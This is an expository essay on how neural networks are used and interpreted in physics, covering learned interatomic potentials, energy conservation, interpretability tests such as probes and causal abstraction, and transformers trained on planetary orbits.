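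These numbers go into a small network with two hidden layers of about 40 units, which returns the atom's energy Eᵢ. Every silicon atom uses the same weights. The total energy is the sum E = E₁ + E₂ + …, and the force on each atom is the negative gradient of that sum,

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the atom's position. Rotating the atoms leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with them. Functions that behave as the forces do are called equivariant. Ruehle gives the example of the force on a moving charge. Rotating its velocity and the electric and magnetic fields, and then calculating the force, gives the same result as calculating the force first and rotating it afterwards.

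Behler and Parrinello trained the network on the total energies of about 8,200 arrangements of 64 silicon atoms. On 800 other arrangements, its typical error was 5 to 6 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, well below the scale of thermal energy at room temperature, 26 meV. The network was about 100,000 times faster than DFT for 64 atoms, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. It also reproduced the structure of molten silicon much better than three guessed formulas did.

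They found many of the training structures by running simulations with early versions of the network. They recalculated several hundred of the resulting structures with DFT, and if the errors were too large, they added these structures to the training set and fitted the network again. Even so, they did not expect a model trained on bulk silicon to work for small clusters of silicon atoms. The cutoff also excluded long-range forces.

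Behler and Parrinello wrote the method's short procedure themselves, and training supplied only the rule that maps an atom's surroundings to its energy. *Introduction to machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations* (2024) points out that the atomic energies computed within the procedure are not physical and serve only to reproduce the total energy.

### Universal potentials

The silicon network had a few thousand weights and covered one element. More recent networks, called universal potentials, cover most of the periodic table. Most of them update the learned information about each atom using that of its neighbours, so an atom's energy can depend on atoms beyond its own cutoff.

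In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models at Meta on about 500 million structures. One input specifies which of five sets of DFT settings the model should imitate, since the settings give different energies. On unseen crystals, the medium-sized model has an average error of 18 meV per atom, within the 10 to 20 that Wood and colleagues consider accurate enough for practical use. For molecules that stick to unfamiliar catalysts, the error in the binding energy is 46 meV, within the target of 100. For gases in unfamiliar porous crystals, it is 294 meV, nearly three times the target. A newer version of the small model evaluates a thousand atoms 24 times a second on one graphics processor, whereas DFT calculations can take hours.

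A popular benchmark, Matbench Discovery, tests how well models predict which of about 250,000 hypothetical crystals are stable. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) report in *ILMlip* that the best score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years, where 1 is perfect. The leading model has 99 million parameters. One of their models has only 0.3 million and scores 0.79, but it simulates 10,000 copper atoms 920 times faster than MACE-OMAT-0, a widely used potential. At that speed, a million steps take less than 15 minutes.

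The same small model is poor at predicting how crystals vibrate and conduct heat. Those properties depend on second derivatives of the energy, and a model can fit the energy closely but get its curvature wrong. On a benchmark for thermal conductivity, where 0 is perfect, the small model's error is 0.63 and the leading model's is 0.08. Hänseroth and Dreßler's models also predict densities for molten alkali chlorides that are 11 to 18 per cent too low. Part of this error comes from the training data, which were computed with a DFT approximation that leaves out a weak attraction between atoms.

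### Unfamiliar configurations

A long simulation reaches configurations of atoms that no training set contained. Early versions of Hänseroth and Dreßler's model predicted that atoms would attract each other at very short distances, where their nuclei actually repel. They added a known formula for the repulsion between nuclei at short range and a switch that turns off the learned energy as the repulsion grows.

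Further training can introduce a similar problem. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a universal potential to simulate a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved metal ions, which was unlike anything in the potential's training data. The simulations sampled a biased set of configurations. After further training on these configurations alone, the potential simulated chemical reactions that don't exist, because it had reached arrangements outside the new training set. Simulation failures also reduce a potential's effective speed. In the comparison by *UniFFBench* (2025), universal potentials differed only fourfold in raw speed, but more than 53-fold after accounting for simulations that failed to finish.

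Good benchmark results can hide errors even in simple systems. In *MLIP Detective*, Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to look for failures in the potential MACE-MPA-0. For carbon monoxide on a copper surface, the benchmark tested only the molecule's resting position, where the potential's binding energy was within 0.04 electronvolts (eV) of experiment. But the potential also predicted a barrier of 0.21 eV as the molecule left the surface, while DFT calculations on the same path gave a rise of only 0.02 eV. At room temperature, a barrier 0.19 eV too high would make escape more than a thousand times slower, other things being equal. Okuno and colleagues work for Preferred Networks, whose own potential was in the comparison, but the DFT check does not depend on that potential.

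They also found 27 combinations of metals and molecules for which MACE-MPA-0 assigns a bound state more energy than the separate parts. All 27 belong to a group of 40 for which the training data probably mixed two incompatible DFT settings, and none of the 72 combinations outside that group had the problem. The error was probably in the function the network was trained to fit, so fitting the same data more closely would not have removed it.

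### Energy conservation

The total energy of an isolated system stays constant. A simulation can reproduce this only if the forces do no net work around any closed path, which is true exactly when they are the gradient of some energy. Behler and Parrinello's design guarantees this by calculating the forces as derivatives of a predicted energy. Some later networks predict the forces directly, because skipping the derivative makes them two to three times faster.

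Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested a network that does this on simulated water. Its force errors were only about 30 per cent larger than those of a comparable network with gradient forces. Yet in a simulation of isolated water, the temperature, which should have fluctuated around a constant value, rose by about seven degrees per picosecond (a millionth of a millionth of a second). It rose about ten times faster with ORB, a general-purpose model not trained specifically on water. The temperature rose because the small errors at each step added energy instead of cancelling out.

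Artificial cooling can keep the average temperature near its target, but with one common method the hydrogen and oxygen atoms still settled at different temperatures, up to 10 per cent off. Bigi and colleagues note that a network can learn rotational symmetry from rotated copies of its training examples but can't learn to conserve energy this way, because conservation concerns how the forces change from place to place. They used the fast direct forces for most steps and corrected them with gradient forces at every eighth step, which removed the heating and made the simulation only about 20 per cent slower. Wood and colleagues train their small and medium models on direct forces first and then switch to gradient forces.

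Breen and colleagues had a similar problem when predicting the motion of three bodies. The energy was typically wrong by about 1 per cent, and in close encounters the error could reach ten times the energy. They added a step that moves the predicted positions and velocities to nearby values with the correct energy, which reduced the error to about one part in 100,000. The orbits can still be wrong, because many incorrect positions and velocities also have the correct energy.

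Gradient forces don't guarantee a correct simulation either, because they may conserve the wrong energy. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) shows by explicit construction that a network trained to match energies and forces can still produce simulations that visit configurations with the wrong frequencies.

### Prediction and understanding

E and colleagues argue that neural networks are less foreign to physics than they seem. The equations for the flow of a complex gas have long relied on tables or subroutines to relate pressure, density and temperature. Similarly, a simulation with a learned potential still moves atoms by Newton's laws and uses the network only to compute the energy.

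In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, the philosopher Meskhidze defends a similar use of networks in cosmology. Cosmologists run a few slow simulations of the universe and train a network to fill in the results for other values of the physical constants. She considers such a black box harmless because anyone who wants a physical explanation of a result can go back to the simulation. This defence also applies to the three-body network and to interatomic potentials, but it is weaker for parton distributions, which have no slower calculation to go back to.

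Emily Sullivan, whom Meskhidze discusses, argues that an opaque model can still provide understanding if there is enough evidence linking it to the phenomenon. Doctors know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding. There is no comparable evidence for a network meant to infer sexual orientation from faces. Meskhidze objects that a well-established link is not enough, because the network may have learned an accidental correlation instead. An astronomer who uses a network to find planets around other stars needs to know whether a detection was based on a real sign of a planet.

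Her objection explains why an accurate fit supports only limited conclusions. Such a fit justifies using the network for inputs like those in the tests, and for the quantities that the tests measured. It gives no reason to think that the network contains the law behind the data, or that a short formula exists at all. Physicists can sometimes learn more from the restrictions they impose on a network. The silicon network could not use information from beyond 6 Å, so its accuracy shows, without any inspection of its weights, that atoms farther away matter little to the energy of bulk silicon.

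Meskhidze distinguishes teaching a network known physical laws during training from building them into its architecture. In her two case studies, both methods improved the predictions, but only building the laws into the architecture made the network easier to interpret.

A network may also extract a physical quantity that nobody gave it. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2018) in which a network distinguished a hypothetical new particle from background events. The network received only basic measurements, such as momenta, from which physicists would normally calculate the particle's mass, which shows up as a bump in a histogram. When Chang and colleagues reweighted the events to flatten the histogram, a previously very successful network failed badly. This is good evidence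 that it had relied on the mass, though not that it calculated the mass as a physicist would. Boge and de Regt add that the other histograms changed much less clearly, so someone without the concept of mass might not have noticed what was missing.

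## How to test whether a network carries out an algorithm

Chang and colleagues could show that their network relied on a particle's mass, but not how it calculated the mass. To learn which steps a network carries out, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes between input and output. They also need a way to tell a correct account of those steps from one that only sounds plausible.

### Accuracy outside the training range

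The easiest test is to try inputs outside the training range, which doesn't require access to the weights. If a network trained only on numbers below 1,000 reliably adds larger ones, it can't be using a lookup table. But success doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. To add 589, it might carry digits or add 600 and subtract 11.

Failure on longer numbers is ambiguous too, since even a network that carries digits may not have enough layers to add them. It is also hard to know which sums were in a language model's training text. A related test, the inductive bias probe, gives a network small new data sets and examines how it extends them.

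### Linear probes

A linear probe is a separate model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activations. To look for the sum a + b, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activation vector h at some layer, and chooses constants w and k that bring w·h + k as close as possible to a + b. If the probe is also accurate on new inputs, the layer contains enough information to recover the sum.

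A probe can succeed on a representation that plays no causal role in the network's behaviour (*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2021). This can easily happen with sums. Suppose a layer with activations h holds a and b separately, so that w₁·h = a and w₂·h = b. Then (w₁ + w₂)·h = a + b, so a linear probe can find the sum even though the network has not yet added a and b.

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can do even more of the computation itself or memorise the answers. Researchers tried to correct for this by controlling for how much a probe could memorise, or by favouring probes with a short description, but they never settled the matter, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025).

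### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can test whether a network uses a component by ablating it, which means removing it or fixing its output at zero or at its average. If a network trained to add then adds badly, it depended on the component, but the test doesn't show what the component computes. Setting the output to zero can also cause errors simply because later layers never received that value in training. If the network adds as well as before, another component may be doing the same job.

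In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with the one from another input and check whether the output changes as expected. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates the effect of changing a hidden value in a tiny network with two true-or-false inputs, where a positive output means true. For the inputs false and true, the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2. Setting the first hidden value to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to true.

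Researchers use both methods to measure how much of the input's effect on the output passes through a component. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that this amounts to testing a chain of three variables, from the input through the component to the output. Such a test can locate the parts of a network that matter, but most algorithms have more steps than this chain.

### The faithfulness score

Once researchers have a list of components that seem to matter, they can ablate everything else and see how well this circuit does alone. A common version of the faithfulness score is

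faithfulness = (P_circuit − P_ablated) / (P_model − P_ablated),

where P_model is the full model's performance, P_circuit is the performance of the circuit alone, and P_ablated is the performance with the circuit ablated as well. If the full model gets 90 per cent of sums right, the circuit 74 per cent and the fully ablated model 10 per cent, the faithfulness is 64/80, or 0.8.

A high faithfulness score can hide large differences between the model and the circuit, because it compares only their totals. Suppose each gets 90 of 100 sums right, but they never fail on the same one. The faithfulness is 1, although they disagree on 20 sums. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. In this example it would be 0.2.

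A circuit error of zero means only that the circuit's outputs match the network's. The whole network, treated as its own circuit, has zero error but explains nothing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which concerns outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the activations that an explanation predicts at each layer to match the model's own.

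### Circuits written by hand

Writing a circuit's weights by hand requires understanding them, whereas a faithfulness test does not, because the circuit keeps its trained weights. Olah and colleagues built a curve detector by hand. Later, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the main ideas of the trained circuit to build a small artificial network from scratch. They tested both sets of curve detectors on synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, and the artificial neurons responded approximately like the trained ones.

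The match supports the description of the circuit, but synthetic curves are much simpler than photographs, where the small weights that the description leaves out could matter more. A stricter test is to put the hand-written detectors into the trained network and measure how well it still classifies photographs.

A good copy of some neurons can also miss other features in the same layer. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features at a time, to find additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the set known from individual neurons.

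### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed as a way to study neural networks, tests an algorithm's intermediate steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then S + c. For (2, 3, 4), S is 5 and the output is 9. For (5, 1, 7), S is 6 and the output is 13. Running the algorithm on (2, 3, 4) with S replaced by the 6 from the second run gives 6 + 4 = 10.

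Researchers then make the same swap in the network. They run it on (5, 1, 7), copy the activations that supposedly hold S, and insert them into a run on (2, 3, 4). An output of 10 agrees with the algorithm. If the output stays at 9, the activations probably don't hold S, and if it becomes 13, they may hold the complete answer.

One swap is not enough, because an algorithm that first computes b + c would also give 10, by taking 1 + 7 = 8 from the second run and adding it to 2. If the second run uses (5, 1, 8) instead, the original algorithm still gives 10 but the alternative gives 11. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

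The network may also spread S over several neurons. Suppose the sum of two neurons' values represents S and their difference represents something else. The values are 1 and 4 in the run on (2, 3, 4), and 4 and 2 in the run on (5, 1, 7). To change S from 5 to 6 and nothing else, a researcher has to set them to 1.5 and 4.5, which keeps the difference at 3. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, uses gradient descent to find such combinations. It rotates the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back.

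Matches are often only partial. An accuracy of 0.8 could mean that the network uses the algorithm for most inputs and another method for the rest, or that it does something else that often has the same effect. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines this problem in GPT-2 small, on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares several algorithms at each layer. In some algorithms, the layer holds the three numbers separately, in others it has added two of them, and in one it has added all three.

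### More than one algorithm can pass

Even a perfect score may not show which algorithm the network carries out. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several short procedures compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

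The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where the gates could be. They found 159 ways to assign gates to places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

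The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. But two different algorithms passed the same test perfectly, which is a serious result. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a language model's many tasks might also reduce the number of possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there has to show why.

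Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that each layer retains enough information to identify the input, that some activation vector at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

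This is because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. In the swap above, it could in effect recover the inputs from the activations, compute that the answer should be 10, and output activations from which the remaining layers produce 10.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with up to 410 million weights. One prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, although those models can't do the task. In a different experiment, on small networks that compared vectors, one of the algorithms never scored above about 50 per cent with any map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a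 map that was still too simple, so a match that exists in theory can be hard to find.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, a linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model learnt the task. Restricting the maps in this way rules out the absurd matches with random weights, but it assumes that networks encode the relevant quantities linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found exceptions. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. The restriction would not help with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues assigned gates directly to groups of neurons.

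Researchers can also require the match to hold on new inputs. The nonlinear maps passed this test on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new, which is good evidence that they had memorised something about the names. The test can rule out more when the new inputs differ more from the old ones. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the only new ones are those four with added noise.

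A preference for short explanations counts against nonlinear maps if the map's length is included, because a map that computes the algorithm itself will usually be long. However, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Preferring simpler explanations also left more than one for the XOR network, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. A trained network also might not use the shortest procedure.

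Uniqueness may matter less than it seems. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations with different basic quantities and identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. The more relaxed view is often enough for deciding between column addition and a bag of heuristics. The two explanations predict different results for larger numbers and when someone alters a carry, so tests can separate them even if they can't separate two versions of column addition.

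### Proofs that use an explanation

Researchers can measure both the length and the accuracy of an explanation if they use it to help prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and on average they were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

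The proposed explanation is that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. For the numbers 40, 38, 12 and 5, about 92 per cent of the attention goes to 40, so the model returns 40.

Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works, but takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues found much shorter proofs. In one, they separated the paths through the model, which let them use inputs with at most three different numbers to draw conclusions about every input. That proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Using the full explanation of how the model works reduced this to about two million operations, but the best guarantee with that many operations was only 70.2 per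 cent.

The guarantees fall because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, the explanation ignores a number's position in the list. Setting the effect of position on attention to zero barely changed the models' accuracy, but a proof must allow for the most damaging position effects possible. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally better for models that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of explanations researchers find by other methods.

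An explanation can be right even if it yields a poor guarantee. Small errors in successive weight matrices may largely cancel in practice, but a proof that can't show this has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the guarantee became worthless. They also found no shortcut for the part of the proof that concerns copying. These difficulties arose in a single-layer model and would probably be much worse in a language model.

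### Predicting better than random sampling

*Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes a test that does not require a readable algorithm. An explanation of the network can be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but a computer program must be able to use it to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same time. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of one hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

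For example, suppose a program takes 100 bits and returns 1 for 49 per cent of inputs. Distinguishing this from 50 per cent takes about 10,000 random samples. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, running the program once for each of their 1,024 settings gives the exact figure. The explanation would be complete even if the program had no rule for those 1,024 cases. By this standard, a network can be part algorithm and part lookup table.

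The advantage can be much larger for rare events, such as the catastrophic outputs that ARC ultimately wants to predict. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the overall probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

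An explanation could pass a test on a single question by simply stating the average, so ARC requires good estimates across many randomly chosen versions of the question. ARC also requires the program to deduce its estimate from the network's structure rather than assume that the inputs it has tried are typical, but it has no formal definition of this requirement. An explanation as long as the weights could pass, so success would show that the explanation captures the network's structure, not that the network carries out a short algorithm.

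The principle remains a conjecture. In 2025, ARC developed a method for MLPs with random weights that matched sampling in experiments, and sketched a proof. For trained networks, it reported only partial progress, on two-layer MLPs in which training changes only the second layer.

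## Predicting orbits and Othello moves with or without the underlying rule

Planetary orbits and board games are useful for testing what a network has learned because researchers know the rules that generated the data. A planet's next position depends on the positions, velocities and masses in its system, and the legal moves in a game depend on the board. A network has a world model if it internally represents this state and the rules that generate the data. A network with a world model of orbits would track each planet's position and velocity and compute the gravitational forces between the bodies. But a network could also predict orbits accurately by some other method.

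### Networks built around forces

Symbolic regression is an automatic search for a short formula that fits the data. The user chooses the variables and the allowed operations. A popular program, PySR, starts with random formulas, repeatedly alters and combines them, and keeps those that fit best for their length. Suppose the force is 1 at distance r = 1, 0.25 at r = 2 and 0.0625 at r = 4. The formula 1/r is too large at the last two points. Both 1/r² and a polynomial with three coefficients fit all three points, but 1/r² is shorter, so the search should prefer it. With many variables there are far too many formulas to try, so it is hopeless to search for one that describes an entire large network.

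In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, published in 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the network into parts that match the physics. They used a graph network with a node for each body and an edge for each pair. One small network, the same for every pair, takes the properties of two bodies and returns a list of numbers called a message. Each body adds up the messages it receives, and a second small network turns the total into the body's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same form,

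aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the acceleration of body i, mᵢ is its mass and Fᵢⱼ is the force on it from body j. The messages correspond to the forces, and the second network to the division by mass.

Training did not require the messages to equal the forces, since the first network could, for instance, double every force and the second could halve the total. Cranmer and colleagues penalised messages with many non-zero numbers, which encouraged the network to use only as many as the force has components. The messages then came out close to linear combinations of those components, and symbolic regression on them recovered the known force laws. The same method gave a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in cosmological simulations, which was more accurate on unfamiliar data than the network it came from.

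Pablo Lemos and colleagues applied the approach to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023). They trained a graph network on 30 years of motion data for the Sun, the planets and the large moons. They did not supply the masses, so these were also learned during training. Symbolic regression on the learned force returned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

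The result is impressive, but Lemos and colleagues had built most of classical mechanics into the network. They assumed that acceleration is force divided by mass, that two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, and that the laws are the same at every place and in every direction. The network had to learn little more than how the strength of the force depends on the masses and the distance. As with Behler and Parrinello's silicon network, the designers wrote the procedure and training supplied one function within it. Unlike the silicon network's function, this one has a short formula, and the network fitted it closely enough for a search to find that formula.

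### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network without this structure would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. Each sequence gives the positions of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The stars have between half and five times the mass of the Sun, and the orbits vary widely in size and shape. The simulation ignores the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. To turn positions into tokens, they divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins.

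On unseen systems, the predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. For predictions one step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, it was still about a thousand times smaller.

Accurate predictions do not always identify a law. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) give the example of an object on a circular orbit whose acceleration towards the centre is 1/r² under one law and r under another. Both equal 1 at radius 1, so an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle under either law. Even an endless, error-free recording of that orbit would not show which law holds. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would, because its initial acceleration is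 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

The simulated orbits contained enough information to rule out the linear law. Under that law, all orbits around a given star would take the same time regardless of size, but in the simulations larger orbits take longer.

But a network could still predict these orbits without computing any force. Johannes Kepler found that planets move on ellipses with the Sun at one focus nearly 80 years before Newton published his explanation. Given the ellipse and the time the planet takes to complete it, the planet's position follows from Kepler's equation,

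M = E − e sin E,

where M grows steadily with time by 2π per orbit, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and the angle E fixes the planet's place on it. Vafa and colleagues produced their training data by solving this equation, so even their simulator had no need to calculate a force at each step.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out which method the network used, Vafa and colleagues studied how it generalised from a few new examples, a test they call an inductive bias probe. They reasoned that a network with a Newtonian world model should readily learn new quantities that depend on the Newtonian state.

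In one of their simpler experiments, for example, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five squares. The state is the walker's current square. From square 1, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to square 2. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises according to the walker's square, two sequences that end on the same square should always receive the same prediction, and sequences that end on different squares should often receive different ones. The predictions need not be correct. If none of the examples ends on square 4, the network may predict either label for that square, as long as it predicts the same one for every sequence ending there.

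Vafa and colleagues score both properties from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1. A transformer trained on such walks scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart, although the move it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The underlying algorithm only has to add or subtract one at each step, which may suit the LSTM's repeated update better than the transformer's fixed stack of layers.

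For orbits, the state consists of continuous quantities (relative positions, relative velocities and masses). Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 points each, with a weighted sum of those quantities as the value to predict, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. They then compared its predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer's predictions for two inputs should have been close wherever the oracle's were, but it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

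### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. For the planets of the solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 single-planet systems and at two points from each of 1,000 test systems. To see which law the predictions followed, they ran symbolic regression on five random samples of 1,000 test points, allowing formulas of up to 20 symbols, which is more than Newton's law needs. In the results below, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

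| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The oracle in this experiment made its predictions by averaging the two labelled examples with the most similar states. Symbolic regression on those predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples.

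Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. A more cautious reading is that no short formula describes this function well, so each search returned a different poor fit. That would still be evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law, which is a short formula.

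The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path barely depends on that mass, which cancels out of its acceleration. The transformer could infer the mass only from the two labelled points in each test system, whereas the oracle was given it. Two other experiments avoid this problem. In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their motion determines both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), does decrease with distance but is not Newton's law.

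They ran a smaller test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's full path and the force at ten points, with no hint that these numbers were forces, and had to estimate the force at the other points. Most of the estimates were poor. The test covered only five planetary systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### Bins and neighbouring positions

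In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to choices in the transformer's design, one of which is dividing space into 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so the vectors for bins 3,500 and 3,501 are at first no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the range. The network must learn during training which bins are neighbours.

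Liu and colleagues examined the weights that Vafa and colleagues had released. The best linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of 0.86, so its typical error was still more than a third of the coordinate's standard deviation. The vectors roughly separated the four quarters of a circular orbit, but within each quarter the order of the points was badly scrambled. In experiments with simple sine waves, the quality of this spatial map followed

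1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker". They argue that a network that cannot recover distances cannot compute a force that depends on them. But as they admit, the map might be stored in a nonlinear form, and the network's predictions were far too accurate for it to have lost the planets' positions.

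The bins are unnecessary if the network takes the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well, which Liu and colleagues traced to accumulating errors. When the network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the next input, and with continuous coordinates the small errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Bins limit this drift because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate imperfect inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave smaller errors than bins at every amount of data they tried.

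### Two positions or a hundred

The network still did not represent forces precisely, and Liu and colleagues traced this to its context length, the number of past positions it can use. In Newtonian mechanics, the current position and velocity determine what happens next, and two successive positions are enough to estimate both. Liu and colleagues therefore compared transformers with context lengths of 2 and 100 positions.

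Linear probes recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999 when the network's context was two positions, compared with about 0.9 when it was 100. They recovered the size and shape of the ellipse better with the longer context, with an R² of 0.998 compared with about 0.9. The scores changed gradually at context lengths in between. Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network is Newtonian, because it computes forces, while the long-context network is Keplerian, because it fits an ellipse to all the earlier points and continues the curve.

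The long-context network also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two. Training that rewards only accurate predictions therefore does not favour the force calculation when a long context is available. Liu and colleagues obtained the force calculation by shortening the context, which removed the points that curve fitting needs.

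### What the force probe adds

It is less clear that the short-context network discovered force. For a small time step Δ, three successive positions nearly determine the acceleration:

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δ) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δ)] / Δ².

The short-context network receives the two earlier positions and predicts the third, so anyone can calculate the force from its inputs and output alone. For a circular orbit with radius 1 and acceleration 1, and the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, the three x-coordinates are 0.9801, 1 and 0.9801 when the planet crosses the x-axis. The formula gives an x-acceleration of −0.997, and the true value is −1. A linear probe could do this calculation if the activations contain the three positions, whatever method the network used to predict the third.

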